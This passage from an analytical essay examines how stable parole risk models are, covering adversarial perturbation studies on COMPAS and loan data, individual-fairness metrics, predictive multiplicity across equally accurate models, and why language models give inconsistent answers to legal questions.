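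Fields in a criminal record also constrain each other. A 25-year-old cannot have a first arrest at 30, and someone with no prior cases cannot have a list of prior charges. Correcting one entry may therefore require changes to several others, and a test that alters one field at a time can produce impossible records. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses four types of rule to describe which altered records are possible: fields that cannot change, upper and lower bounds, data types such as whole numbers, and relations between fields.

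The limits on how a field can change depend on the cause of the change. As time passes, a prisoner's age can only rise, and the number of past convictions can fall only if a court overturns or expunges one. A clerk's mistake can raise or lower either number, and correcting a birth date can lower the recorded age. He et al. give age as an example of a field that an attack should not change. That is reasonable when the concern is someone manipulating a record unnoticed, but for parole, keeping age fixed would exclude some of the most damaging errors, because COMPAS weights youth heavily.

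### Similar treatment for similar people

Deciding which files are close is partly a moral question. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, made it the basis of a definition of fairness, under which a classifier should treat similar people similarly. In symbols, for every two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how different the two people are for the purpose of the decision. M(x) is the set of probabilities the classifier gives to the possible outcomes for x, and D measures the difference between two such sets. For a choice between release and denial, D can be the difference between the two people's chances of denial. The condition is a Lipschitz condition with a constant of 1, with d in place of the norm.

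The definition uses probabilities because a rule with fixed answers would almost always fail to meet it. If one man is certain of release and another is certain of denial, D is 1, however similar their files are. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the classifier randomize, so that the chance of release can change gradually. Suppose a parole authority denied release by lottery, using the toy models' probabilities, and set the difference between Prisoners A and B at 0.05. The two prisoners' chances of denial differ by 0.04 under the linear model, which would satisfy the condition for this pair, and by 0.38 under the network, which would violate it.

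Few authorities would want to release people by lottery. They could instead apply the stability condition to the risk score, which would rule out needlessly steep models, and show the score to a board. But if an authority then compares the score with a cut-off, a small change in the input can still reverse the decision.

Whether a model passes depends on d. If the authority had set the difference between A and B at 0.4, both models would have passed. If it had set the difference between every pair of prisoners at zero, only a rule that treated everyone identically would have passed. Dwork and colleagues took d as given. They suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organization might supply it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision.

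Christina Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposed learning the measure from a human arbiter's judgements about how similar particular people are. Will Fleisher objects in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021) that such methods can build the arbiter's biases into the measure. Fleisher also argues that choosing a measure requires moral judgements about what matters, so similar treatment cannot by itself define fairness. This objection seems right, but the condition is still a useful check on consistency once someone has made and defended those judgements.

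Criminal records make it harder to choose a measure of how similar two people are. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision is meant to depend on from the features recorded in the data. Two men may have behaved in the same way but have different numbers of arrests because police patrolled one man's neighborhood more heavily. A measure based on arrests treats them as different, and nobody has a complete record of conduct to use instead.

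Developers decide which criminal records count as similar even when they never write down a measure of similarity. PATTERN, for example, treats four, five and six criminal history points alike but treats three very differently from four. Publishing a measure of similarity would force the developers to explain this difference.

### Attacks on the COMPAS data

He and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of stability on criminal records. They used 7,214 cases from ProPublica's COMPAS data, with 11 fields each, and trained three models on 80 percent of them. Two were weighted sums, namely a logistic regression and a linear support vector classifier, which is fitted to leave a wide margin between the classes. The third was a small neural network. The models predicted a risk category, "medium-low" or "high", so their accuracy does not directly measure how well they predict reoffending.

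The researchers then attacked the remaining cases. The table gives results for two methods that look for the smallest successful change. DeepFool repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and moves the record towards it, while the Carlini–Wagner attack balances the size of the change against its effect on the score. An attack succeeds if the prediction for the altered record differs from the true label.

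| Model | Accuracy before attack | DeepFool success | DeepFool average distance | Carlini–Wagner success | Carlini–Wagner average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 79.6% | 79.3% | 0.41 | 69.5% | 0.24 |
| Linear support vector classifier | 80.0% | 79.8% | 0.24 | 20.8% | excluded |
| Neural network | 81.1% | 80.5% | 0.46 | 72.1% | 0.25 |

DeepFool's success rates are almost equal to the models' original accuracy. Reversing nearly every prediction would produce this result, since the correct 80 percent would become errors and the incorrect 20 percent would become correct. A success rate of 80 percent therefore probably means that DeepFool changed the prediction for almost every record, under all of the models.

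The distances also give little reason to think that the network was less stable than the weighted sums. DeepFool reversed the network's predictions with slightly larger changes than it used for the logistic regression's. The Carlini–Wagner attack found shorter changes, with almost the same average length for both models, but these averages include failed attempts, which tended to be shorter. That attack had a low success rate against the support vector classifier, but He and colleagues suspect that it was poorly suited to the way the model was trained. DeepFool reversed the same model's predictions with an average change of only 0.24, so the low success rate is not evidence of stability.

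Many of these changes would not look small to a parole officer. In one example, the logistic regression had correctly placed an 80-year-old man with no prior offenses in the medium-low category. DeepFool changed his age to 18, his prior offenses to 38, and his race from Caucasian to Native American, and the model then classified him as high risk. The altered record still gave his age group as "greater than 45".

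A model is not unstable just because it rates those two people differently. Two of the other attacks in the study could change each field by at most 0.3, but that limit still allowed large changes. If the researchers scaled the count of prior offenses so that 38 became 1, a change of 0.3 equals about 11 offenses. The attacks also altered an average of 3.9 fields, nearly all of the four numeric ones, whereas a clerk is more likely to get one entry wrong. The experiment compares the three models fairly, but it does not measure how often an ordinary mistake would reverse a rating.

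### Attacks that obey the rules of the data

Simonetto and colleagues designed an attack that produces only possible records. It first follows the gradient towards a wrong answer, with a penalty for each broken rule, and recalculates any field that the others determine. If this fails, the attack runs a genetic search, which generates many altered records, keeps the best and modifies them again. Records are ranked by how well they push the model towards the wrong answer, stay close to the original and obey the rules.

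The experiments covered five network designs and four datasets, none of them about crime in the ordinary sense. The dataset closest to parole contains loan applications with 28 fields. The attack tries to turn a correct rejection into an approval and could change each application by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5.

Before the attack, the five networks correctly identified between 66.4 and 69.5 percent of the rejected loans. Under attack, four of them fell to 7.9, 2.4, 0.4 and 0.0 percent. The fifth, STG, which learns during training which fields to use, kept 53.6 percent. Networks that perform similarly on ordinary cases can differ widely in stability, even on a form with few fields.

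This makes a file with few fields less reassuring. Such a file leaves less room for many tiny changes to add up, which is part of what makes photographs vulnerable, but the same Euclidean limit permits a larger change to each field. A distance of 0.5 spread evenly over 28 fields allows a change of about 0.094 in each, while over the 756 fields of another of the datasets, on network traffic, it allows only 0.018. The larger allowance may explain some of the collapse on loans, although STG's result under the same limit suggests that the network's design matters too.

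The result also depended on the strength of the attack. On the network traffic data, gradient steps alone reversed nothing, and all five networks kept at least 95 percent accuracy, so a developer who stopped there would have certified all five. A genetic search then reduced one of them, TabNet, to zero accuracy. With ten times as many rounds, the search reduced two more to zero, while the other two still resisted it.

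*Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) extended the work to more than 200 models and five datasets. For networks with ordinary training, robustness against attacks that ignored the rules was unrelated to robustness against attacks that obeyed them. One reason may be that the earlier experiments counted impossible records as failed attacks, so a model could look stable merely because the attacker kept producing such records. The benchmark also included malware data with 24,222 fields, on which every design stayed at 93 percent or above under attack, so the number of fields alone is a poor guide to stability.

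A newer type of network, the tabular foundation model, needs no training on the authority's own archive. Developers train it on many artificial tables, and the user then supplies past cases with their outcomes alongside each new case. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two of these models on the loan data. Accuracy fell to 8.5 percent for TabPFNv2 and 10.2 percent for TabICL, compared with 52.6 percent for STG in the same study. A parole authority might find such a model convenient because it requires little technical work, but these results suggest that its decisions would not be stable.

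### Whether simpler models do better

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, compared a weighted sum with a network more cleanly. They trained a logistic regression and a network with 64 hidden units on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The attack could change only six numeric fields, each by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else.

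Without an attack, the network was slightly more accurate than the logistic regression, at 78.3 percent against 76.5. Under attack, it was slightly less accurate, at 62.8 percent against 64.1. The attack reversed 18.6 percent of the network's correct predictions and 14.3 percent of the logistic regression's, so the network was somewhat less stable, though the logistic regression was also quite vulnerable.

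He and colleagues used the same census data and also set a limit of 0.3, yet their attacks succeeded on about 85 percent of records for both kinds of model. The most likely explanation is that the limits were measured in different units. If a field runs from 0 to 38 and has a standard deviation of 5, a limit of 0.3 standard deviations allows a change of 1.5, while 0.3 of the full range allows 11.4. Anyone comparing the stability of two parole models would first have to convert such limits into years and convictions.

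*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares neural networks with kernel models, which score a new case by giving more influence to the past cases most similar to it. The kernel is the function that measures similarity. Kernel ridge regression uses a fixed kernel, while a recursive feature machine adjusts its kernel during training to emphasize the fields that most affect its predictions. On images, kernel models were usually more robust than ordinary networks. The results on tabular data, shown below as percentages of correct predictions, are much less consistent.

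| Data | Limit on change | Network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | no attack | 84.3 | 72.4 | 80.8 |
| | 0.01 | 64.2 | 51.2 | 38.0 |
| | 0.075 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 30.4 |
| Phishing websites | no attack | 94.8 | 92.6 | 95.2 |
| | 0.01 | 42.0 | 31.1 | 63.5 |
| | 0.075 | 31.5 | 32.2 | 41.8 |
| Bank marketing | no attack | 87.8 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
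| | 0.01 | 84.3 | 85.7 | 75.0 |
| | 0.075 | 64.6 | 85.9 | 70.8 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel models are more robust on the phishing and bank data and less robust on the census data. This overstates their robustness on the first two datasets. At the smallest limit, kernel ridge regression did clearly worse than the network on phishing, and the recursive feature machine did worse on the bank data. The comparison is also imperfect because the figures under attack cover only altered records that obeyed the data's rules, and those records can differ between entries. This may be why kernel ridge regression appears to improve slightly on the bank data as the limit grows.

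A recursive feature machine is a kernel model that learns its own measure of how similar people are in order to predict well. If postal codes help it predict arrests, it will treat people from different neighborhoods as less similar. Dwork and colleagues wanted the public to be able to debate such a measure, and nothing in this kind of training makes the learned measure fair.

The stability of trees is harder to compare with that of neural networks, because many attacks need gradients and trees have none. For this reason, He and colleagues left out tree-based models, and Yadav and colleagues leave the comparison to future research. Djilani and colleagues did include random forests and XGBoost, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They found that foundation models were as vulnerable as trees and other networks, and sometimes more so. Changes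 designed to fool a foundation model often fooled the tree models too. A forest like Pennsylvania's is therefore not necessarily stable, even though its lack of a gradient makes it harder to attack directly.

### A small average from a court model

Rosen and Culotta's network is closer to the justice system than the loan and census models are. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 2,533 criminal cases from a mid-sized US city. Each case is a sequence of court proceedings, and the cases contain 19,459 proceedings in total. After each proceeding, the model predicts which of 20 events, such as a guilty plea, a bond decision or a jail sentence, will happen at the next one. Its inputs include the clerk's notes, the charges, the defendant's age, race and gender, and the number of prior cases.

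The model scored 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.18 for guesses based on how common each event is. Both scores overstate performance because the test revealed how many events occurred at each proceeding. Rosen and Culotta intend the model for studying courts and state that nobody should use it to make or influence decisions about a defendant.

To measure sensitivity, they changed one field at a time, kept the others fixed, and recorded how far the predicted probabilities moved. Changing the prior case count moved them by 0.0032 on average, or about a third of a percentage point, changing age by 0.0017, and changing race by 0.0009. By this measure, the predictions appear very stable.

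Individual predictions could have shifted by much more than the average of 0.0032. The average would be the same if the change moved 1 percent of the predictions by 32 percentage points and left the rest alone, or if it moved one of the 20 event probabilities by 6.4 points and none of the others. Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel if the average keeps their signs. For example, rises of 20 points in half the cases and falls of 19.36 points in the other half average 0.0032.

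In the toy parole models, adding two points to the conduct rating raises Prisoner A's probability of reoffending far more under the network than under the linear score. But the average increase over the whole square of possible prisoners is about 0.018 under the network and 0.016 under the linear score, so by this measure the models look almost equally stable. The network concentrates nearly all of its change on the 11 percent of prisoners who start in its steep band or just below it, while the linear score spreads the change widely. To tell the models apart, an auditor would need to see the largest shifts or the share of people whose shift exceeds some limit.

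The model receives a defendant's prior charges as well as the number of prior cases, but the test changed only the number. A defendant's count could therefore become zero while the old charges stayed in the file. Someone with no prior cases would have no prior charges either, so the effect of a record changed consistently could be much larger than 0.0032. It could also be smaller, if the contradiction caused most of the change in the model's output.

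The clerk's notes influence the predictions far more than age, race and gender do. Removing the notes lowered the model's score by 0.038, while removing the other three fields together lowered it by 0.0033. Rosen and Culotta found notes that clerks had filed under the wrong case number. A single mistyped digit in a case number can replace the account of one person's hearing with an account of someone else's.

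## One person, many equally good models

Even if every entry in a prisoner's file were correct, a model's prediction for him would still depend on choices its developers made. They could have trained it on a slightly different archive, started the training program from different random numbers, or chosen another reasonable method. Coker, Rudin and King (2018), in *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, give a small invented example in which an analyst predicts an outcome by averaging the k most similar past cases. The training error is lowest when k is 5, which gives a prediction of 0.60, but values of k from 3 to 7 give predictions from 0.57 to 0.70. If that number were a risk of reoffending and the cut-off for parole were 0.65, the choice of k could decide whether a prisoner was released.

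### Swapping one record

Huang and Vishnoi use a version of uniform stability in which one record is replaced instead of deleted. If A(S) is the model trained on an archive S of N records, and S′ is the same archive with one record replaced, the algorithm has uniform stability β when

|loss(A(S), z) − loss(A(S′), z)| ≤ β

for every such pair of archives and every case z. Developers can obtain this property by penalizing large weights. Huang and Vishnoi study training that minimizes the average loss plus λ times the squared size of the weights, and they prove that

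β ≤ σ²κ² / (λN)

where σ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the score, and κ is the length of the longest possible input. For logistic regression σ is 1. In the two-rating parole example κ² is at most 3, if we count the constant in the score as a third input that always equals 1. With λ = 0.01 and 100,000 records, replacing one record can change the loss, and also the score, by at most 0.003.

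The toy linear score, 8(x1 + x2 − 0.95), would incur a penalty of 1.86, while a model that gives everyone a probability of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.69 and no penalty. Training with the penalty would therefore produce a less steep score, which could make the same decisions but would leave everyone's score closer to zero. If Prisoner A's score shrank from −0.08 to −0.04, one swapped record could not reverse A's release, but 14 might. For someone with a score of −0.002, one swapped record might be enough, so stable probabilities do not guarantee a stable label.

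Huang and Vishnoi tested the penalty on census income data, using an existing algorithm designed to treat men and women equally. They trained pairs of models on different random samples and counted the test cases on which each pair disagreed. The average fell from 70 without the penalty to 25 with λ = 0.02, and accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percent.

### Searching for a model that disagrees

Coker and colleagues define a hacking interval as the range of predictions one person can receive from all the models of a given type that fit the data almost as well as the best one. "Hacking" here means an honest analyst's choices, as in "hackathon". For a person x, the interval runs from the smallest to the largest value of f(x) over every model f whose loss is at most a chosen limit. If the whole interval lies on one side of the cut-off, every acceptable model leads to the same decision for that person.

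Researchers used ProPublica's Broward County data to calculate the interval of scores that acceptable models could give a defendant. The models were linear support vector classifiers that used age, sex, the type of charge, and prior and juvenile offenses. A positive score predicted a new offense within two years. A model was acceptable if its loss on 1,000 other defendants was within 5 percent of the minimum. Among the 663 people with a COMPAS score of 3, 75 percent had intervals that included zero, so acceptable models could predict either outcome. Among the 428 people with a COMPAS score of 8, the figure was 67 percent. One 21-year-old woman with a COMPAS score of 10 had an interval from −2.16 to 0.50, and she did not reoffend.

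Even when all the equally good models agree, they can be wrong. Coker and colleagues report that 121 people with a COMPAS score of 8 had intervals entirely below zero, meaning that every model predicted they would not reoffend, yet 94 of them did. They suggest that some criminal history may be missing from the data. But these people had an average of 8.75 prior offenses, which most models would treat as a sign of high risk, so the paper may have reported the wrong group.

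Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, study the same problem by judging models on their error rate and counting the people whose decisions depend on which equally good model is used. Suppose an archive has 100 past prisoners who differ in two yes-or-no facts, with 25 prisoners for each combination of answers. Those with exactly one "yes" reoffended and the others did not. No model that uses a weighted sum of the two facts can classify all four groups correctly, but four such models each get a different group wrong and the other three right. Any two of these models disagree about 50 prisoners, and for every prisoner, at least one model recommends release and at least one recommends denial.

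Marx and colleagues define two measures using competing models, which are models whose error rate is within a set tolerance of the best model's. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if a single competing model replaced the best one. To compute ambiguity, a solver finds, for each person, the most accurate weighted sum that reverses the best model's prediction for that person. The person counts as ambiguous if the error rate of that weighted sum is within the tolerance.

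On the COMPAS data, with rearrest as the outcome and a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44 percent and discrepancy was 17 percent. The best model was wrong about 32.7 percent of the people it was trained on, so a competing model could be wrong about up to 33.7 percent. Two models can disagree about someone only if one of them is wrong, so discrepancy could have been as high as 32.7 + 33.7 = 66.4 percent. Across eight recidivism datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 percent.

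A less thorough search finds much less disagreement between models. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties to the same COMPAS data, ambiguity appeared to be 10 percent and discrepancy 7 percent. A vendor that reports agreement among a handful of its own models may therefore have missed an equally good model that disagrees.

### How often retraining disagrees

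The existence of a contrary model does not mean that anyone would have built it. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, instead measure how often ordinary retraining changes a person's answer. They draw new training sets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, so that each new set omits about 37 percent of the records. This is a far bigger change than swapping one record. A person's self-consistency is the probability that two of the resulting models agree. If B0 models predict "no" and B1 predict "yes", out of B in total, it is

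1 − 2·B0·B1 / (B(B − 1))

Unanimous models give a value of 1, and an even split gives about 0.5.

The researchers trained 101 random forests on the COMPAS data and repeated this with ten train-test splits. About half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning at least 19 of the 101 forests gave the minority prediction. For nearly a quarter, it was about 0.5, so their prediction was effectively a coin toss that depended on the training sample. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that last share as about 20 percent.

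Whether the burden differs by race depends on the measure. Cooper and colleagues found almost identical self-consistency across racial groups in the COMPAS data. Marx and colleagues searched for models of violent rearrest that would reverse a person's prediction, and found one for 72.9 percent of African Americans and 37.2 percent of white people.

The study closest to a working parole system found a milder problem. Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009, and its ratings inform parole decisions. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built possible replacements for it from records of about 17,500 releases. Each was a short weighted sum with whole-number weights, in which progress in rehabilitation could never raise the predicted risk. They ran the search from ten random seeds, the starting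 numbers for a program's random choices. The seeds led to different scoring rules because the solver ran out of time before finding the best possible answer. They collected 78 models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups.

Two models chosen at random from the 78 agreed about 91 percent of the time on people released in 2019. If 78 models are each wrong about 35 percent of the time, a random pair could agree as little as 54 percent of the time, so these models mostly made the same mistakes, even though their weights varied widely. The disagreements were concentrated among people close to the cut-off.

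This result is closer to the COMPAS findings than it looks. Pairs of models usually agreed, but all 78 agreed on only about 70 percent of people, and the other 30 percent is the figure to compare with the COMPAS ambiguity of 44 percent. A deliberate search for models that disagreed would probably have raised that 30 percent. Singh and Castillo also suggest that their requirements on rehabilitation and error rates excluded some models that would have disagreed.

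### Two labels for a close case

The usual rule, argmax, picks the most probable label. For ambiguous cases, Soloff and colleagues propose the inflated argmax, which returns every label that a small change in the probabilities could make the most probable by a clear margin. With two labels, it returns both when their probabilities differ by less than ε/√2, where ε is a tolerance set in advance. If ε is 0.05, the gap must be less than 0.035, so a prisoner gets both labels when the probability of reoffending is between about 0.482 and 0.518.

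Suppose Prisoner E's probability is 0.49, and deleting one record from the archive raises it to 0.51. The ordinary rule's output changes from "release" to "deny", while the inflated argmax returns both labels before and after the deletion. If the probability rose from 0.47 to 0.51 instead, the output of the inflated argmax would change from "release" to "release or deny", and both outputs would still include "release". The two outputs would have no label in common only if the probability crossed the whole band from 0.482 to 0.518.

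To stop that from happening often, Soloff and colleagues train many models on random halves of the archive and average their probabilities. They prove that, for any archive, any file and any method of training the individual models, the share of records whose deletion would produce a contradictory answer is at most

δ = (1/ε²) × (1 − 1/L) / (n − 1)

where L is the number of labels and n the number of records. With two labels and ε = 0.05, this is 200/(n − 1). In an archive of 100,000 records, at most 0.2 percent could each reverse a given prisoner's answer outright. That is about 200 records, and the limit stays near 200 for an archive of any size. The formula assumes an average over every possible half, so a practical number of models gives a slightly weaker guarantee.

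In a test on 10,000 pictures of clothing, neither averaging nor the inflated argmax was enough alone. A single network was retrained 500 times, each time with a different training image deleted, and for at least one picture the label changed every time. Since 500 separate images are unlikely to have been decisive, the original label was probably a fluke of training. When 1,000 networks were averaged, the label of the worst-affected picture still changed after 96.6 percent of deletions. Averaging combined with the inflated argmax produced no contradictions. It returned the correct label and no other for 88.6 percent of pictures, compared with 87.9 percent for the single network, and returned 1.018 labels per picture on average.

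The guarantee covers the deletion of one record, but not a new archive or an error in the prisoner's own file. Under the toy network, Prisoners A and B lie on opposite sides of the band, so the inflated argmax would give A only the label "release" and B only the label "deny", although their files are almost the same. Under the guarantee, a change from "release" to "release or deny" also counts as harmless, which is reasonable only if the authority treats people with both labels well. If it kept them in prison, deleting one record could still prevent a prisoner's release.

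### The replicability theorem and the road sign

Retraining on an entirely new sample of people is a harsher test than deleting one record. In *Replicability and stability in learning*, Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023) ask how often a learning algorithm can produce exactly the same rule from two independent samples of the same population. They call an algorithm ρ-globally stable if, for every population, there is one rule that it produces with probability at least ρ. They consider problems in which some rule of the chosen type makes no errors, and require the algorithm to be accurate.

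Chase and colleagues prove that an algorithm with ρ = 1 percent cannot, in general, be turned into one with ρ = 99 percent. For any positive value of ρ, however small, there is a learning problem for which no accurate algorithm can guarantee more. An algorithm can, however, be designed to choose almost always from a short list of accurate rules that depends on the population but not on the sample. If L is the smallest list length that suffices for every population, the best achievable ρ is exactly 1/L.

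The proof uses topology. It can be pictured as a map on which each point is a possible population, colored by the rule the algorithm produces most often there. No single rule is accurate everywhere, so the map has several colors. Where regions meet, a tiny change in the population changes the most frequent rule, and the algorithm must divide its output among the rules whose regions touch. Chase and colleagues show that for rich enough types of rule, many regions must meet at some point on the map.

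The list must be at least as long as the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases for which rules of that type can produce every possible pattern of answers. For a freely weighted sum of 26 yes-or-no answers plus a constant, the VC dimension is 27. For any sufficiently accurate algorithm that learns such sums, there is therefore some population on which it produces no single rule more than about 3.7 percent (1 in 27) of the time. This result assumes that an error-free rule exists, which is not true of real parole data, but *Local Borsuk-Ulam, Stability, and Replicability* (2023) notes that dropping the assumption cannot shorten the list.

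The theorem is less alarming for an individual prisoner than that figure makes it seem, because two rules count as different even if they disagree only about one rare kind of file. In the error-free setting, if every rule on the list is wrong about at most 1 percent of people, any two disagree about at most 2 percent. The large disagreements on COMPAS data arise because models on that data are wrong roughly a third of the time.

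University of Copenhagen's *New study pinpoints the weaknesses in AI* (2024), which publicized the theorem, illustrates it with a different problem. It describes a self-driving car that misreads a road sign because of a sticker, and quotes Yehudayoff as wanting the output to stay almost the same when the input changes slightly. In the theorem, the input is the sample of data from which an algorithm learns. A sticker changes the input to a classifier that has already finished learning. The effect depends on the classifier's margins, which the theorem does not limit. If a car maker trained one network, installed it in every car and never retrained it, the theorem would have no bearing on how the cars read signs, but a sticker might still cause them all to misread one.

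### When a random seed decides

Coker and colleagues observe that someone could call a negative decision unfair simply because an equally good model predicts the opposite. A parole authority owes a prisoner reasons that concern him, and the random seed used to train a model is not such a reason. But models with equal overall error rates may not be equally good for people like him, so one of them may be right about him for a sound reason nobody has identified. And if his risk really is close to the cut-off, he has no clear claim to either decision. In that case, a reversal under a new seed is evidence that the data are not enough to decide his case. The injustice is in treating the case as settled, especially when the authority could have discovered the reversal by retraining the model.

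Averaging many models is the simplest remedy, and it removes most of the dependence on any one seed. But someone still has to choose a cut-off and which kinds of model to include. Cooper and colleagues add the option of abstaining when the models disagree too much, which improved self-consistency and accuracy. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) also suggests that users could abstain when competing models give one person conflicting risk estimates. If a fifth or a quarter of cases are close to a coin toss, abstention would send many prisoners to a parole board, whose decisions are also inconsistent. A board can at least hear evidence that the models lack, as Louisiana's did in Alonzo Allen's case.

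Another reply is to accept a lottery among close cases, since equal chances are a fair way to treat people whom the evidence cannot separate. A random seed is a poor lottery because the developers draw it once, so a man who loses will lose again at every hearing until they replace the model. Choosing a model at random for each hearing would be fairer, but Singh and Castillo note that the people affected often dislike randomization.

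The researchers prefer to give the prisoner the benefit of the doubt by using whichever of the 78 models rates him the lowest risk. On the 1,881 people released in 2019, this policy wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people than a typical single model but missed about 75 more who went on to reoffend. Its balanced accuracy was nearly the same, at 70.6 percent compared with 70.0 for the single model. Part of the benefit may come from leniency alone. About 55 percent of the training cases were reoffenders, compared with 29 percent of the people released in 2019, so the models probably overestimated risk. A single model with a more lenient cut-off might have done as well.

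The policy's effect also depends on how many models the authority consults, because the lowest rating falls as the number of models grows. Under Coker and colleagues' 5 percent tolerance, at least two-thirds of the defendants with a COMPAS score of 8 had some acceptable model that predicted no new offense. An authority would have to fix the set of models in advance, or nearly everyone would get the benefit of the doubt.

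When a person makes the final decision, it is unclear how much differences between models change it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, points out that research on competing models generally does not test whether their differences affect the people who decide. A parole board might treat a 0.49 from one model and a 0.51 from another alike, but Louisiana's rule does not allow that.

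## Language models asked who should win a case

Retraining can change a model's prediction about a prisoner whose file has stayed the same, but a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can change its answer to the same question even without retraining. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) measured how often this happens on disputes that had divided judges, in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*.

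Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which one judge dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 model to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and to change the names, because the models under test had probably seen the original opinions. They then asked three models which party should win each case, repeating the identical question 20 times per model. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in the choice of words, to 0.

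Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. A question counted as unstable if even one of the 20 calls gave a different answer from the rest. If a model names the less common winner 5 percent of the time, there is about a 64 percent chance that it will do so at least once in 20 calls. If every unstable question had split ten to ten, two randomly chosen calls on the same question would have disagreed about 27 percent of the time for Gemini and 6 percent for Claude, averaged across all 500 questions. Many splits were less even, so the real rates were lower.

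A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in the weight given to each argument. One free speech case depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and each model gave answers on both sides of that question. The difficulty of the legal questions explains only part of the instability, because the models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on 24 questions, about twice as many as chance would produce. Claude's greater stability did not make it more accurate. It agreed with the court 52.9 percent of the time, compared with 53.9 percent for GPT-4o.

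### Tests on newer models

Those three models are now several generations old. Tests of newer models use other questions, so they don't show how today's models would do on the 500 cases. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on grading texts for qualities such as toxicity. The researchers repeated each request, added a random string of characters to the instructions, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. Averaged over the three tests, the share of verdicts that changed ranged from 2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 9 percent for a version of Grok 4.1. Ordinary items should produce fewer changes, because the researchers picked items likely to leave the models uncertain.

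In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), a study of persuasion, GPT-5.5 gave the same judgement in all three runs on 89.8 percent of items. The runs used different random seeds, which allowed more variation than Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's tests did.

More complicated outputs vary more. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a system that lists the legal issues in a court judgment. In two runs on the same 50 judgments, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed, the system divided only 30 of them into the same issues both times. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models answered questions about healthcare on five- and seven-point scales, ten times each. They gave their most common answer in a median of 63 to 84 percent of runs, depending on the question. A parole board that asked a model for a risk rating from 1 to 10 should therefore expect more variation than one that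 asked for yes or no, although a change from 4 to 5 may matter less than a change from yes to no.

### How identical text gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every possible next token, and the software divides the scores by a setting called the temperature and converts the results into probabilities. A lower temperature gives the highest-scoring token a higher probability. At temperature 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the text would be the same every time if the scores were exactly the same.

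The scores can differ because computers round their sums. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Many language models round this coarsely because they run in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits instead of the usual sixteen or so.

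On a shared server, the order in which the chip adds numbers depends on other people's requests. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the server processes requests together in batches whose size varies between runs, and that the chip splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. A prisoner's file could therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times.

These differences usually have no effect, because the most likely token stays the same. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that when two tokens are almost tied, a small difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may then diverge because each new token depends on the earlier ones. If one token in a thousand were close enough to flip, a 500-token analysis would have a 39 percent chance of diverging. Many divergences would only swap one synonym for another, but some could lead the analysis to favor the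 other party. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked the models to reason step by step before naming a winner, which gave small differences more chances to affect the answer.

They could not confirm that this was the cause, because the models were proprietary. Researchers who control the hardware can test it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, with the software always choosing the most probable token. Accuracy on mathematics and programming problems varied between the combinations, but the variation almost disappeared when the calculations used a 32-bit format, which keeps about seven digits. Models that write out long reasoning varied more than others. But o1, which also reasons at length, was unstable on 28 percent of the 50 legal questions it received, a smaller share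 than GPT-4o, even though its temperature was fixed at 1.

### A repeatable answer can still depend on wording

A board that ran its own model on fixed hardware could probably get the same answer every time. That would not make the answer well founded. Suppose one wording of a question gives "release" a score 0.5 higher than "deny", and an equally fair wording gives "deny" the same advantage. At temperature T, the probability of "release" under the first wording is

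1 / (1 + e^(−0.5/T))

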